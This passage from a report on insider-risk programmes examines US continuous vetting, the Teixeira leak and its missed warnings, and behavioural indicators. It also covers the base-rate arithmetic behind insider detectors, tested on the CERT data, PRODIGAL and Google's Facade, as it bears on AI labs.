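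The analyst then validates the alert by checking that it is about the right person, not someone with the same name, that the arrest meets the threshold, and that the government hasn't already considered it. If the engineer reported the arrest on Monday morning, the alert adds nothing. If the alert is valid and new, DCSA's investigators gather the facts, which may include asking the engineer for court papers, and adjudicators decide how the arrest affects the clearance.

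Adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, known as SEAD 4, which took effect in 2017. The guidelines cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- sexual behaviour, personal conduct, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- finances, criminal conduct and outside activities
- the handling of protected information and the use of information technology

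Each guideline lists facts that raise concern and facts that reduce it. Unpaid debts, for example, count less against someone if they followed a divorce, an illness or a lost job and the person is repaying them. Adjudicators must consider the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was and whether it could expose the person to blackmail. They must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Company insider-risk teams usually publish no such list of what counts against an employee or what the employee can say in reply.

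Most outcomes are less severe than revocation. Adjudicators may decide that the arrest doesn't matter, or DCSA may work with the engineer to resolve the problem. Since February 2024 DCSA has also granted contractors' staff conditional eligibility, which lets them keep the clearance under monitoring, according to *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*. In more serious cases DCSA suspends or revokes the clearance. A contractor that receives notice of a suspension must immediately cut off the employee's access to classified material, but the rule doesn't cover pay, reassignment or dismissal. An engineer whose employer has no unclassified work to give him may lose his income before anyone has decided his case.

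### Who is enrolled

By October 2021 DCSA had enrolled all Defense Department clearance holders in continuous vetting, some 3.6 million service members, civilians and contractors. In January 2025 Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025) reported that all national security staff were enrolled, including about four million clearance holders. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025) put the total at about 4.18 million people for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

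Progress has been slower for "public trust" staff, whose jobs don't involve national security but could be abused in ways that damage confidence in the government. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which covers April to June, put their enrolment at 54 percent, double the share three quarters earlier. All of them were originally due to be enrolled by September 2025. Across the whole vetted workforce, 78 percent were enrolled, and the council expects to enrol everyone by September 2028.

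Enrolment doesn't guarantee continuous vetting. According to a note in GAO's 2025 report, DCSA's director confirmed that some enrolled public trust staff were not receiving it. National security staff receive an intermediate set of checks, and the council expects to move them to the full set in fiscal 2028 if the new computer system is ready.

At the end of June 2026 DCSA retired periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. The number agencies scheduled had already fallen from 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 to 73 in the last quarter before the change. People still have to update their questionnaire answers. In May 2026 DCSA (2026) announced that contractors' staff at every clearance level must submit a new questionnaire every five years. For someone with a Secret clearance this is twice as often as under the old ten-year cycle, although no investigator has to follow up.

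The council nonetheless rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, because delays in improving continuous vetting had limited its effectiveness.

### What the alerts contain

The most detailed public breakdown of alerts, and one of the oldest, is a slide for contractors (DCSA, 2021). DCSA counted 44,000 valid alerts, of which 19,000, or 43 percent, were "actionable" because they contained something the government didn't already know. Most concerned criminal conduct or money. The slide doesn't give the number of alerts that analysts rejected as invalid, so the share of all alerts that were valid is unknown.

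The government therefore already knew about 57 percent of the valid alerts, because the person or someone else had reported the matter. That share covers only the kinds of event that appear in databases. The remaining 43 percent were new to the government, which is still a substantial gain. ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Process* reported that 8,000 of the 14,000 contractor staff with alerts in fiscal 2021 had not disclosed the problem themselves, although the rules require it. A hidden arrest raises more concern than a reported one, because it suggests the person may hide other things too.

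These early figures are hard to reconcile. The blog gives 14,000 people as about 6 percent of cleared contractors, but DCSA's slide shows more than 975,000 contractors enrolled, of whom 14,000 would be about 1.4 percent. The slide also lists a 6 percent "rate" of alerts without defining it, and it's unclear whether the 44,000 alerts cover the whole Defense Department or only its contractors.

Continuous vetting clearly finds problems sooner. DCSA estimated that its alerts arrived on average 7 years and 1 month before the next reinvestigation was due to start for people with Secret clearances, and 2 years and 7 months before for those with Top Secret. If problems arose evenly over the cycle, the average lead would be about five years for Secret and two and a half for Top Secret. The estimated lead for Secret is longer than that, perhaps because many holders are young soldiers who had only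 recently received their clearances. The estimates slightly overstate the benefit, since some of these problems would have come to light between reinvestigations anyway.

Czyz told Congress that the number of alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a job-board article based on the council's charts, gives a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled in late 2025, and reports that total volume had begun to fall by then.

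With 4.18 million people enrolled, that rate means about 47,000 new alerts a quarter, or 190,000 a year. If one clearance holder in 1,000 were an insider, there would be about 4,200 insiders. Even if every one set off an alert each year, they would account for only about 2 percent of alerts. That share is the right measure for an AI company that wants to catch thieves, though not for the whole programme, which also exists to find people who have become unreliable without betraying anyone. At the same rate, a lab with 4,000 staff would receive about 180 new alerts a year, nearly all of them about arrests and unpaid bills. The true number would probably be lower, because AI researchers earn far more than most soldiers and tend to be older.

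*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter. It classed 92 percent as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent as high, and took 13 days on average to review an alert. The department's total is several times DCSA's, from a much smaller workforce, so it must be counting events that DCSA would filter out. Even so, about 10,000 alerts a quarter would be high risk.

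### Clearances lost and cases left open

The quarterly progress reports don't give the number of people who lose their clearances because of an alert, so people outside the government can't tell whether the 19,000 actionable alerts of 2021 led to 10,000 revocations or 100. They also can't calculate the programme's false-positive rate, since an accurate alert about an arrest can still concern someone who is safe to employ. In December 2025 GAO said that agencies' data on how long clearances take, and on whether agencies honour clearances granted elsewhere, was too unreliable for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to use in overseeing the process.

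At a meeting of a government advisory committee in September 2026, LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors complained that they had no reliable timeline for resolving alerts, even though some of the affected employees were still working in trusted positions. An employee can therefore be trusted with his current access but unable to change projects. DCSA officials replied that they were still developing measures of how the agency manages and resolves alerts, and that some people were hard to reach because they had changed employers.

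The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of alerts awaiting fuller investigation tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. Automation has reduced the work of detecting problems far more than the work of resolving them. The CIA had the same difficulty with its unresolved polygraph cases, although DCSA investigators at least have a specific arrest or debt to examine.

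### What agencies and contractors told GAO

For its 2025 report, GAO surveyed 45 agencies, which employ about 80 percent of federal staff, and a sample of 626 contractors. Agencies said that the main benefit of the reform was timely information about their staff, and that this information came mostly from continuous vetting.

| Ability to manage risk | Agencies | Contractors (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
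| Improved | 51% | 22% |
| No change | 27% | 45% |
| Reduced | 9% | 8% |
| No basis to judge | 13% | 25% |

The gap between the two columns may reflect who sees the alerts. Agencies receive the information and can act on it, while an estimated 35 percent of contractors had at least some trouble finding out about investigations that followed an alert on their own employees. The contractor estimates have a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points, and the agency results can't be generalised to the rest of the government. The results are also weak evidence about continuous vetting in particular, because respondents gave opinions on the whole reform, including faster hiring, and GAO didn't ask how many insiders they had caught.

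Technology was the most common complaint. Of the 43 agencies to which the question applied, 42 found it at least somewhat hard to adapt their own computer systems. One agency had spent months preparing to use a new system for deciding cases before learning that DCSA would cancel it.

### The delayed computer system

That cancelled system was to be part of National Background Investigation Services, or NBIS, the software meant to support every stage of vetting. The Defense Department began developing it in 2016, after the theft of the personnel records, and planned to finish in 2019. It missed that date and later ones, and in early 2024 DCSA paused the work to replan it. The agency is now moving its data to the cloud and rewriting the code of its old systems instead of building everything new. It aims to finish by the end of fiscal 2027.

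Czyz put spending through fiscal 2024 at $2.4 billion, with about $1.1 billion spent on developing NBIS and $1.3 billion on keeping the old systems running. The department expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule. DCSA had not identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they slipped, or analysed how likely it was to meet the planned dates. Officials answered that such methods don't suit small teams delivering software in short cycles. The delays so far support GAO's doubts about the schedule. Between April 2025 and January 2026 the government postponed at least 46 percent of the milestones linked to NBIS, and the end date for the whole reform has moved from 2026 to 2028.

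Continuous vetting still runs on the older systems rather than NBIS, so DCSA could enroll millions of people despite the NBIS delays. But a third of the agencies that GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted their own continuous vetting, and the tools for handling the growing number of alerts have yet to be delivered. A company that wants to vet a few thousand staff would have a much smaller task, though it would still need a quick way to close cases, which DCSA lacks.

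### Has it caught a spy?

When DCSA finished enrolling Defense Department staff in 2021, its director, William Lietzau, gave examples of what the system had found. In one case, the checks revealed a warrant for attempted murder five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation, and another case involved terrorism (Bertuca, 2021, *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*). The old system might have missed both for years.

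Neither person was a spy or a leaker. No publicly known espionage or leak case appears to have begun with one of these record checks. Jack Teixeira, an airman, posted classified documents online after the department had enrolled all its clearance holders. The government might keep a success secret to protect its methods, but spy cases usually reach open court, where prosecutors often describe how the investigation started.

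Continuous vetting searches for events that other institutions have already recorded, such as arrests and missed payments. An engineer who photographs a document creates no such public record. Financial records are also a poor guide. An alert about debt may be useful before someone is recruited, since debt can make a person more vulnerable, but their credit record may improve once a foreign service starts paying them.

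The case for the programme rests on prevention, which is as hard to observe as deterrence. If DCSA suspends clearances because of gambling debts, it may stop someone who would have sold secrets two years later, but it will also suspend far more people who would have stayed loyal. The published figures can't show whether the programme has prevented any espionage.

### What a private lab cannot copy

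A lab could buy part of this system from commercial services, which monitor court records and credit files for private employers, subject to the employee's permission and privacy law. But private employers can't search the government's terrorism databases or classified files, and the FBI sends Rap Back notices only to bodies with legal authority to receive them. Some proposals for AI labs would avoid these limits by having the government do the vetting.

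Even full access would help a lab less than it helps the Defense Department. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold a clearance, whereas AI labs employ many foreign nationals. American databases contain little about a researcher who arrived two years ago, so a clean result is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The researcher's finances, family and any criminal record are mostly in another country, whose government may be the one the lab is worried about.

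Labs would also have difficulty getting their employees' consent. People with clearances accept intrusive checks as a condition of seeing classified information, and DCSA (2026) requires contractors' staff to sign fresh releases with each five-year questionnaire. They must also report foreign travel and contacts, and lying on the form is a federal crime. A lab can ask its staff to sign something similar, but it can usually do no more than dismiss someone who refuses or lies. It also competes for the same few researchers with companies that may not ask them to consent to such checks.

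In return for this consent, the government must follow a set procedure before it permanently revokes a clearance. The clearance holder receives a written statement of reasons, can request the documents behind it, and can reply with a lawyer's help. Contractors' employees can have a hearing before an administrative judge and then appeal. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and left the merits of such decisions largely to the executive branch. Suspension also comes before the hearing, so a person can lose access for months even if they win the case.

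Most private employees in the United States have less protection than this, because their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. A lab that adopted repeated record checks could write its own version of the procedure, with published criteria, written reasons and a reviewer from outside the security team. This would cost little compared with the checks, and would let staff correct a mistaken match or explain an old debt before they lost their jobs.

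## Jack Teixeira and warning signs that were seen but not reported

Record checks can find only what a court, a bank or a border officer has already written down. Colleagues and managers see far more of an employee. Jack Teixeira, an airman, posted secret US documents online in 2022 and 2023. His colleagues and managers noticed behaviour directly related to the leak and told him to stop, but left his access unchanged.

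### What his supervisors saw

Teixeira joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in 2019 and maintained computer networks for an intelligence wing on Cape Cod. He did not analyse intelligence, but his job gave him access to the systems that carried it.

Prosecutors told the court that Teixeira's high school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about guns, Molotov cocktails and racial threats, and that the local police refused him a firearms permit because of it. When he applied again, he cited his government position as evidence that he could be trusted. He received a Top Secret clearance in 2021. The Air Force inspector general later found that the clearance process had identified possible concerns about him but that nobody had told his unit, which might otherwise have acted faster.

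Teixeira shared the secrets with a small group on Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players. One member told the FBI that Teixeira at first typed out passages, then began taking documents home to photograph because he feared being caught transcribing them at work.

In May 2023 prosecutors filed three internal memoranda from Teixeira's unit describing earlier warning signs. In September 2022 a colleague saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put the paper in his pocket, and his superiors ordered him to stop taking such notes. In October he asked unusually specific questions at an intelligence briefing, and his superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives" and concentrate on his own job. At the end of January 2023 a supervisor saw him reading intelligence on a classified machine again. The inspector general counted at least four security incidents, according to CBS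 News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* (2023).

The photographs began a few months after the order against note-taking. The reprimand may have done little more than change his method.

### Why it went no further

The inspector general's report came out in December 2023. According to the Air Force's summary, quoted in Stars and Stripes (2023), people in the unit failed to act "after becoming aware of his intelligence-seeking activities". Investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was disclosing what he read. The supervisors saw an airman who was too curious, and most of them knew of only one or two incidents.

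A smaller number of people in Teixeira's unit knew enough to report him. According to the inspector general, they deliberately held back the full details because they feared security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a report would probably have led to restrictions on Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months.

The unit had also made it hard to tell what counted as a violation. Its leaders had encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work. The inspector general criticised this practice because it blurred the need-to-know principle. An airman who read too much could seem to be doing what his leaders had encouraged. Night-shift staff had little supervision and could be alone for hours, and no control on printing would have caught an unusual number of pages.

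The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, including the wing commander, who lost his command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman Who Allegedly Leaked Documents*. Penalties like these should make other supervisors more willing to report, but they also encourage them to report trivial matters to protect themselves.

### What the logs recorded

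The classified networks recorded Teixeira's activity throughout, and prosecutors used the records to show that, starting in early 2022, he opened hundreds of classified documents unrelated to his job. One log showed that he opened a particular document in February 2023, about a day before another Discord user reposted its contents. On 6 April, the day the leak became national news, he searched classified reporting for the word "leak".

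The FBI gave the court a different account of how he was identified. On 10 April, agents interviewed a member of the Discord group, who described a man called Jack who lived in Massachusetts and said he was in the Air National Guard. Discord's billing records supplied his full name and address, and agents arrested him on 13 April. The logs corroborated the identification. They were useful for reconstructing events, but nobody had connected them with his supervisors' reports. Anyone who had looked up his account in the logs after the October warning would have found months of reading outside his job.

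Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of retaining and transmitting national defence information. A federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

### The critical path

Security teams usually explain such cases with the critical path model. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015), published in the CIA's journal, gives the standard account. A person starts with predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder that affects judgment, a record of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile interests. Stress follows, for example from a death in the family, debt or a bad performance review. Under stress, the person begins to worry others by, for example, quarrelling with colleagues, ignoring security rules or hiding foreign travel. The employer then responds badly, perhaps by ignoring the behaviour, investigating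 it poorly, or dismissing the person so abruptly that their grievance deepens.

Risk grows as these factors accumulate, in roughly that order. Shaw and Sellers add that few employees show all of them, and that good luck or a well-judged intervention can take a person off the path.

One example is Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst who gave classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. The Army had ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and psychological advice not to deploy her. After a violent episode, it took away her weapon but not her access to classified information.

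Teixeira's threats at school, his repeated breaches and his unit's failure to report them fit three of the model's four stages. The fourth, stress, fits less well. At sentencing, his lawyers described him as an isolated young man with autism who wanted to teach his friends about world events, a motive with no obvious trigger.

A model this broad will fit most cases in hindsight. Its last stage is especially hard to use in advance, because a manager who thinks his own response is adequate will not count it as a warning sign. In a later overview for CREST, a British research centre, Shaw adds "crime scripts", the preparations that accompany an insider's actions. These are easier to recognise, but they come late.

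### How often convicted spies showed the signs

The Defense Department has studied spies for decades. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider*, an industry-association paper, reports that Shaw and two colleagues spent two years on such a study in the late 1990s and identified a set of psychological traits that insiders shared. Shaw and Sellers collected figures from several later sources.

| Sign | How common | Group studied |
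|---|---|---|
| Difficulties with alcohol | 20 of 24 | Convicted US spies |
| Drink-driving conviction | 7 of 24 | Convicted US spies |
| Bad event at work before contacting a foreign government | 78% | Insiders in a database kept with the Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Bad event at work before handing over secrets | 92% | The same database |
| Significant earlier violations, including arrests | 30% | People who attacked critical-infrastructure computer systems |
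| Conduct that had already drawn the employer's attention | 80% | Offenders who misused an organisation's computers |
| Another person had specific information about the plan | 31% | Attacks on financial firms' systems |

The evidence for these percentages is weak. The alcohol figures come from a Defense Department guide for clearance adjudicators, and with only 24 spies, the true rate of drink-driving convictions could be between about 15 and 50 percent. The figures on bad events at work come from an unpublished preliminary analysis, which is also cited to support the claim that the factors appear in sequence. Shaw and Sellers' footnotes don't make clear which study produced the 80 percent figure.

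Some of the rise from 78 to 92 percent is automatic and isn't evidence of mounting pressure. A spy hands over secrets after making contact, so the second count covers a longer period and can't be lower than the first.

The last row is relevant to Nevo's claim that somebody around the insider has usually suspected something. Coworkers knew of the plan in about a fifth of the financial attacks, which is 64 percent of those where anyone else knew. People can suspect a colleague without knowing his plan, so Nevo may still be right. But training staff to report will not help when they have nothing definite to report.

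### What hindsight leaves out

These figures all describe people who had already done harm, so they don't show how common the same signs are among employees who never do any. A sign is useful only if it is much rarer among those employees.

A bad event at work can be a poor review, a stressful office or a quarrel. If 60 percent of innocent staff had one over the same period, a guess that may well be too low, then about 3 insiders and 2,400 innocent people would show this sign in the lab of 4,000 with four insiders. One in 770 of the people showing it would be an insider, compared with one in 1,000 of all staff.

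A drink-driving conviction is a better indicator. If 5 percent of innocent employees had one, spies would be about six times as likely to have one. Even then, only about one in 170 employees with a conviction would be a spy.

Divorce, drinking, debt and arguments at work often occur together, so looking for several of these signs at once helps less than it seems to. Running a second test on the same logs has the same limitation.

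Hindsight also changes what investigators find. After an arrest, they interview the spy's family, read years of his personnel files and ask about his father's drinking. Nobody investigates a loyal colleague this way, though his file may contain just as much. Spies who behaved strangely may also be the ones who get caught, in which case the records are little help in understanding discreet ones. And convicted spies have reason to blame drink or grief for what they did.

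Shaw and Sellers acknowledge part of this problem when they write that only a small minority of people with these traits turn against their employer, and that the ability to predict who will do so is "not well established". Yet they also suggest giving each employee a risk score and comparing it with known cases. Known cases are almost all offenders, so the comparison would show how much an employee resembles an offender but not how much he resembles everyone else. The missing study would score ordinary employees on the same scale, using assessors who do not know which files belong to offenders.

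Some of the indicators would flag certain groups of AI lab staff much more often than others. Shaw and Sellers treat immigration from, or family visits to, places associated with an adversary as a possible sign. Their example is Ana Montes, an analyst who spied for Cuba, and the travel they list includes a year in Madrid and summers with her family in Puerto Rico, which is US territory. They also count what they call Manning's gender identity disorder among her predispositions. A security team that adopted the list without evidence of how common these indicators are among innocent people would mostly be recording who is foreign, ill or unusual.

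Teixeira's supervisors saw a different kind of conduct. He pocketed notes on secret material and went back to it after two orders to stop. Few colleagues would do those things, and someone could check whether they happened. Suppose that half of all insiders, but only one innocent employee in 500, ignored two direct orders about sensitive files. At the lab, that would flag 2 insiders and 8 innocent people. These shares are invented, and the number of innocent people would be far higher in a workplace where everyone is encouraged to read everything. But ten people are few enough for someone to check each one's access logs, which are better evidence than anyone's impression of the person.

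### Help before accusation

Defenders of behavioural indicators reply that this arithmetic wrongly treats the indicators as a test for spies. Shaw and Sellers mean the model to guide decisions about employees who have already come to attention. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* likewise expresses the hope that recognising the signs in employees will let employers "potentially divert them from destruction". If employers respond to heavy drinking with treatment, it matters little that only one in 170 of the drinkers is a spy, because the others need treatment too.

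This is the best argument for indicators, but it holds only while the help stays separate from the investigation. If employees can lose a clearance or a place on a project for requesting counselling, those in trouble will hide it, and colleagues will help them. Shaw and Sellers list why coworkers stay silent: they do not want to endanger a career, they fear retribution, or they believe that management favours the person. Teixeira's unit, which feared an overreaction, fits the first reason well. A lab that wants coworkers to report concerns would need a mild and predictable first response that staff know about in advance.

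A harsh response can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for spying on executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said his motive was the security staff's rudeness when they removed him, though this is an offender's own excuse. They add that dismissed employees carried out more than 80 percent of sabotage incidents against critical-infrastructure computer systems. This figure omits dismissed employees who did nothing, but it is a good reason to close a person's accounts before the dismissal meeting.

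It is not known whether early help prevents espionage. Shaw and Sellers describe cases in which employers failed to help, but they do not compare similar employees who did and did not receive help. Help can still be worthwhile for a lab, for the same reasons that any employer offers it.

Gentle treatment is not enough when the warning sign is a breach of security. Teixeira's supervisors spoke to him, ordered him back to his own work and kept the matter within the unit, much as a considerate manager might with an over-eager junior. They also needed someone to check his account and suspend his access to intelligence files during the check, and neither step would have accused him of anything.

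Reporting also depends on visible signs, and people who know the indicators can avoid showing them. Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the insider-threat division of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, where he had worked since 2019 with a Top Secret clearance. In March 2025 he sent an email attacking the Trump administration and offering secrets to a friendly foreign government, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* (2026). ClearanceJobs, citing the Washington Post, identified the country as Germany. When it charged him, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia said the FBI had opened its operation after a tip about the offer, so his approach to an outsider exposed him. JNS reported that he copied classified material at his workplace and passed it to an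 undercover FBI agent he believed was a foreign official. Agents arrested him on 29 May 2025 after he left material at an agreed spot. He pleaded guilty to a single count on 26 August 2026, and no report of a sentence had appeared by early October.

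## Experiments that look for insiders in activity logs

The logs of Jack Teixeira's reading were available for months before anyone examined them. Behaviour analytics software is supposed to examine such logs automatically. Researchers need logs that contain insider activity to test it, but companies that have caught an insider seldom publish theirs, which also contain a good deal of information about innocent colleagues. Most experiments therefore use synthetic data, and a few add simulated insider activity to real logs.

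### A simulated company

The standard test data are the CERT data, named after the security team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute and the company ExactData made them for Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes the software, which simulates 500 days in a large organisation. It creates a workforce with managers, projects and friendships, gives each employee a personality and a level of job satisfaction, and then generates everyone's daily activity. These factors affect one another. For example, if the company lays off an employee's friends, his job satisfaction falls and he starts logging in late.

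The files record logins, thumb-drive connections, web visits, emails and copies of files to removable drives. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, list the five insider plots in release 6.2:

- An employee begins working after hours with a removable drive, uploads data to WikiLeaks and leaves.
- An employee looks for a job with competitors and steals data on a thumb drive.
- A system administrator steals a supervisor's password and sends an alarming mass email.
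- An employee searches other people's computers and emails files to his home address for three months.
- An employee affected by layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real logs, so they chose most of the settings themselves and called those choices "largely ad hoc". Their data can be used to test whether software finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but not whether those users are more likely to be insiders. In *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*, which accompany release 4.2, the creators state that after-hours logins and thumb-drive use "are intended to be significant", so a detector that learns to flag late logins has learned an assumption they built into the data.

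The innocent employees in the CERT data are unrealistic too. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Google's own insider detector, argues that real staff behave far less predictably than simulated ones. A detector tested on the CERT data may therefore produce many more false alarms in a real company.

### Seventy insiders or five

Jurišić and Tomičić reviewed 131 studies that used the CERT data. Nearly half relied on release 4.2, which has 1,000 users and 70 insiders. Fewer than a quarter used release 6.2, which has 4,000 users and only 5 insiders. One user in 14 is an insider in release 4.2, compared with one in 800 in release 6.2. The dataset's creators warned that release 4.2 has an "unrealistically high amount" of planted activity.

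The effect on a detector's score is large. Suppose the same software flags 90 percent of insiders and 1 percent of innocent users in both releases.

| | Release 4.2 | Release 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Insiders | 70 | 5 |
| Insiders flagged | 63 | 4.5 |
| Innocent users flagged | 9 | 40 |
| Precision | 87% | 10% |
| F1 score | 0.89 | 0.18 |

Studies in this area often report the F1 score as their main result. It combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. The software is equally good in both columns, and the scores differ only because the base rates differ, as Bayes' rule predicts. Jurišić and Tomičić call the resulting literature a "performance bubble".

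Release 4.2 also makes training easier. Glasser and Lindauer's team wrote each plot by hand, so the 70 insiders follow only a few scripts, and a detector trained on some of them will recognise the others. Release 6.2 has only five insiders, which is too few to measure sensitivity well. A detector that catches all five could still miss almost half of a larger group of similar insiders.

Overall accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the polygraph. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), release 4.2 contains 32,770,222 recorded activities, of which 7,316 are malicious, so software that labeled every activity innocent would be 99.98 percent accurate. *OrgForge-IT* reports that *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) achieved 96.61 percent accuracy on several releases combined, but that figure means little unless we know what share of the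 test activity was malicious.

Jurišić and Tomičić found that studies rarely report how many alerts an analyst must review to find one insider, or how long detection takes. Both would be more useful to a security manager than the measures studies usually report. Jurišić and Tomičić also found that the choice of what to measure about each user affected results more than the complexity of the model.

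### Real employees and planted plots

ADAMS moved from simulated staff to the records of about 5,500 real employees at an organisation DARPA did not name. A commercial monitoring tool, SureView, recorded roughly 1,000 actions per person per working day, including emails, instant messages, printing and file use. The organisation replaced names with codes before researchers saw the data.

Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues then acted as a red team, people who play the attackers. They wrote fictional stories about insiders and inserted the matching activity into the records of real users, as they describe in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. The defence contractor SAIC and four universities built a system called PRODIGAL to find the inserted activity, and learned which activity it was only after submitting their results.

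*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) covers 16 months of data in which a red team planted 54 instances of 28 plots. The plots included a logic bomb (hidden destructive code) left after layoffs, an employee selling login details, and three colleagues stealing designs to start their own company.

### From daily counts to a ranked list

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the methods used in the first two months.

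1. The software reduces each person's day to about 100 numbers, such as attachments sent, pages printed and files copied to removable drives. On Tuesday the engineer copies 40 files.
2. It compares each number with the same person's other days that month, with all staff on the same day, and with the person's own group. Forty files may be the engineer's highest total of the month but normal in a group that delivers files to customers. The researchers got their best results by ranking each day against the person's own other days.
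3. It creates fake days by drawing each number separately at random from the real values. The individual numbers are realistic, but the combinations often aren't. A classifier (a program that sorts examples into groups) learns to distinguish real days from fake ones, and a real day that resembles the fakes gets a high anomaly score.
4. It sorts every user-day, meaning one person's activity on one day, from the highest score to the lowest. An analyst starts at the top and continues until the time runs out.

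Combinations of measures matter a great deal. When the researchers removed the 29 measures that looked weakest individually, the method's accuracy index fell from 0.970 to 0.793. On this index, which the National Research Council also used for the polygraph, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An analyst who watched only a few obvious signs would therefore miss much of what the software detects.

Comparing people's activity with their own past can miss a theft, because someone who copies many files every day will look normal on the day he steals some.

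### How many people an analyst had to review

PRODIGAL's combined ranking had an average accuracy index of 0.85 over the 16 months, with monthly results from 0.75 to 0.93. The index measures the whole list, but an analyst reads only the top. Two of PRODIGAL's methods show how much this matters in September 2012, when the red team had planted activity on 98 user-days. One was the general anomaly score described above, and the other looked specifically for an ambitious employee recruiting colleagues to steal designs.

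| User-days reviewed | Planted days found by the general score (index 0.970) | Planted days found by the specific search (index 0.806) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 2 | 12 |
| 500 | 3 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 72 | 48 |

Precision among the top 500 days was 0.6 percent for the general score and 8.6 percent for the specific search. The specific search was therefore far more useful to anyone who could review only 500 days, despite its lower index. It did well because the red team happened to plant a very similar plot. Over the full 16 months, the combined ranking generally beat searches designed for particular plots.

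Reviewing people is more realistic than reviewing days, because an investigator wants to know about the person. In October 2012, the 5,500 employees included six planted conspirators. A method that scored each person's whole month ranked them 30th, 90th, 100th, 138th, 166th and 228th. An analyst working down the list would have had to review 228 people to find all six, which would take 114 hours at half an hour each for one month's data. Reviewing the first 30 people might have been enough, because the first conspirator's contacts could lead to the others.

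Three of the top 100 people were conspirators, a rate about 27 times their share of the workforce. That is a useful improvement on choosing people at random, but reviewing all 100 would still mean reading the records of 97 people who were not conspirators.

Goldberg and colleagues report a more impressive result for the same month. The best method ranked a planted day 17th for one group of conspirators and 13th for the other, out of about 150,000 user-days. But the researchers identified the best method only after seeing the answers, and a different one was best in most months. An analyst at the time could not have known which ranking to trust. Automatically combining the methods solved much of this problem, and the combined ranking's average index was only slightly below that of each month's best method.

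The true false-alarm rate is unknown because PRODIGAL's developers assumed that all the real activity was innocent, when some of the employees ranked above the planted insiders may have been misusing their access. PRODIGAL was also slow. Loading a month of records took up to ten days, calculating the daily numbers two more, and running the detectors seven, so a theft on the first of the month would have been detected about seven weeks later. The developers also set up a faster version that scored real records weekly for security staff, but they published no results from it.

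### Google's detector

The strongest published results come from Facade, which Google has used since 2018. It checks whether a particular person would normally open a particular document, given their role, team, projects and meetings and the people who have opened the document before. A single unexpected file can therefore raise an alarm, whereas PRODIGAL looks for unusual quantities. Google's engineers trained Facade only on ordinary activity, so they needed no examples of real insiders.

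Kantchelian and colleagues tested their detection system by mixing simulated attacks into Google's real logs. It identified attackers with a false-positive rate below 0.01 percent per person per day, and single suspicious events with a rate as low as 0.0003 percent. They designed it to produce ten investigations a day in a company of more than 100,000 employees, and accepted that so few alarms would mean missing more insiders. They also report that within weeks it uncovered several malicious events nobody had suspected. These claims come from the engineers who built the system, but no CERT study reports anything similar.

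At a company with 4,000 staff, a false-alert rate of 0.01 percent a day would produce up to 100 false alerts in a working year, which is easy to manage. If the company had four insiders and Facade caught all of them, about 4 percent of the people flagged would be insiders.

Facade also ignores unusual events when several people with similar coworkers do similar things at about the same time. This rule should prevent many alerts when a research team adopts a new dataset, for example. It might also hide conspirators on the same team, like the three colleagues in the red team's plot. Google's engineers assume that corrupting several people is much harder than corrupting one.

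A more serious limitation for AI labs is the assumption that an insider will behave unusually for his role. A researcher who steals his own project's training code opens files that he opens every day. Facade could detect him exploring other teams' work, but a company would have to monitor where he sent the files to catch the theft itself.

### Language models as log analysts

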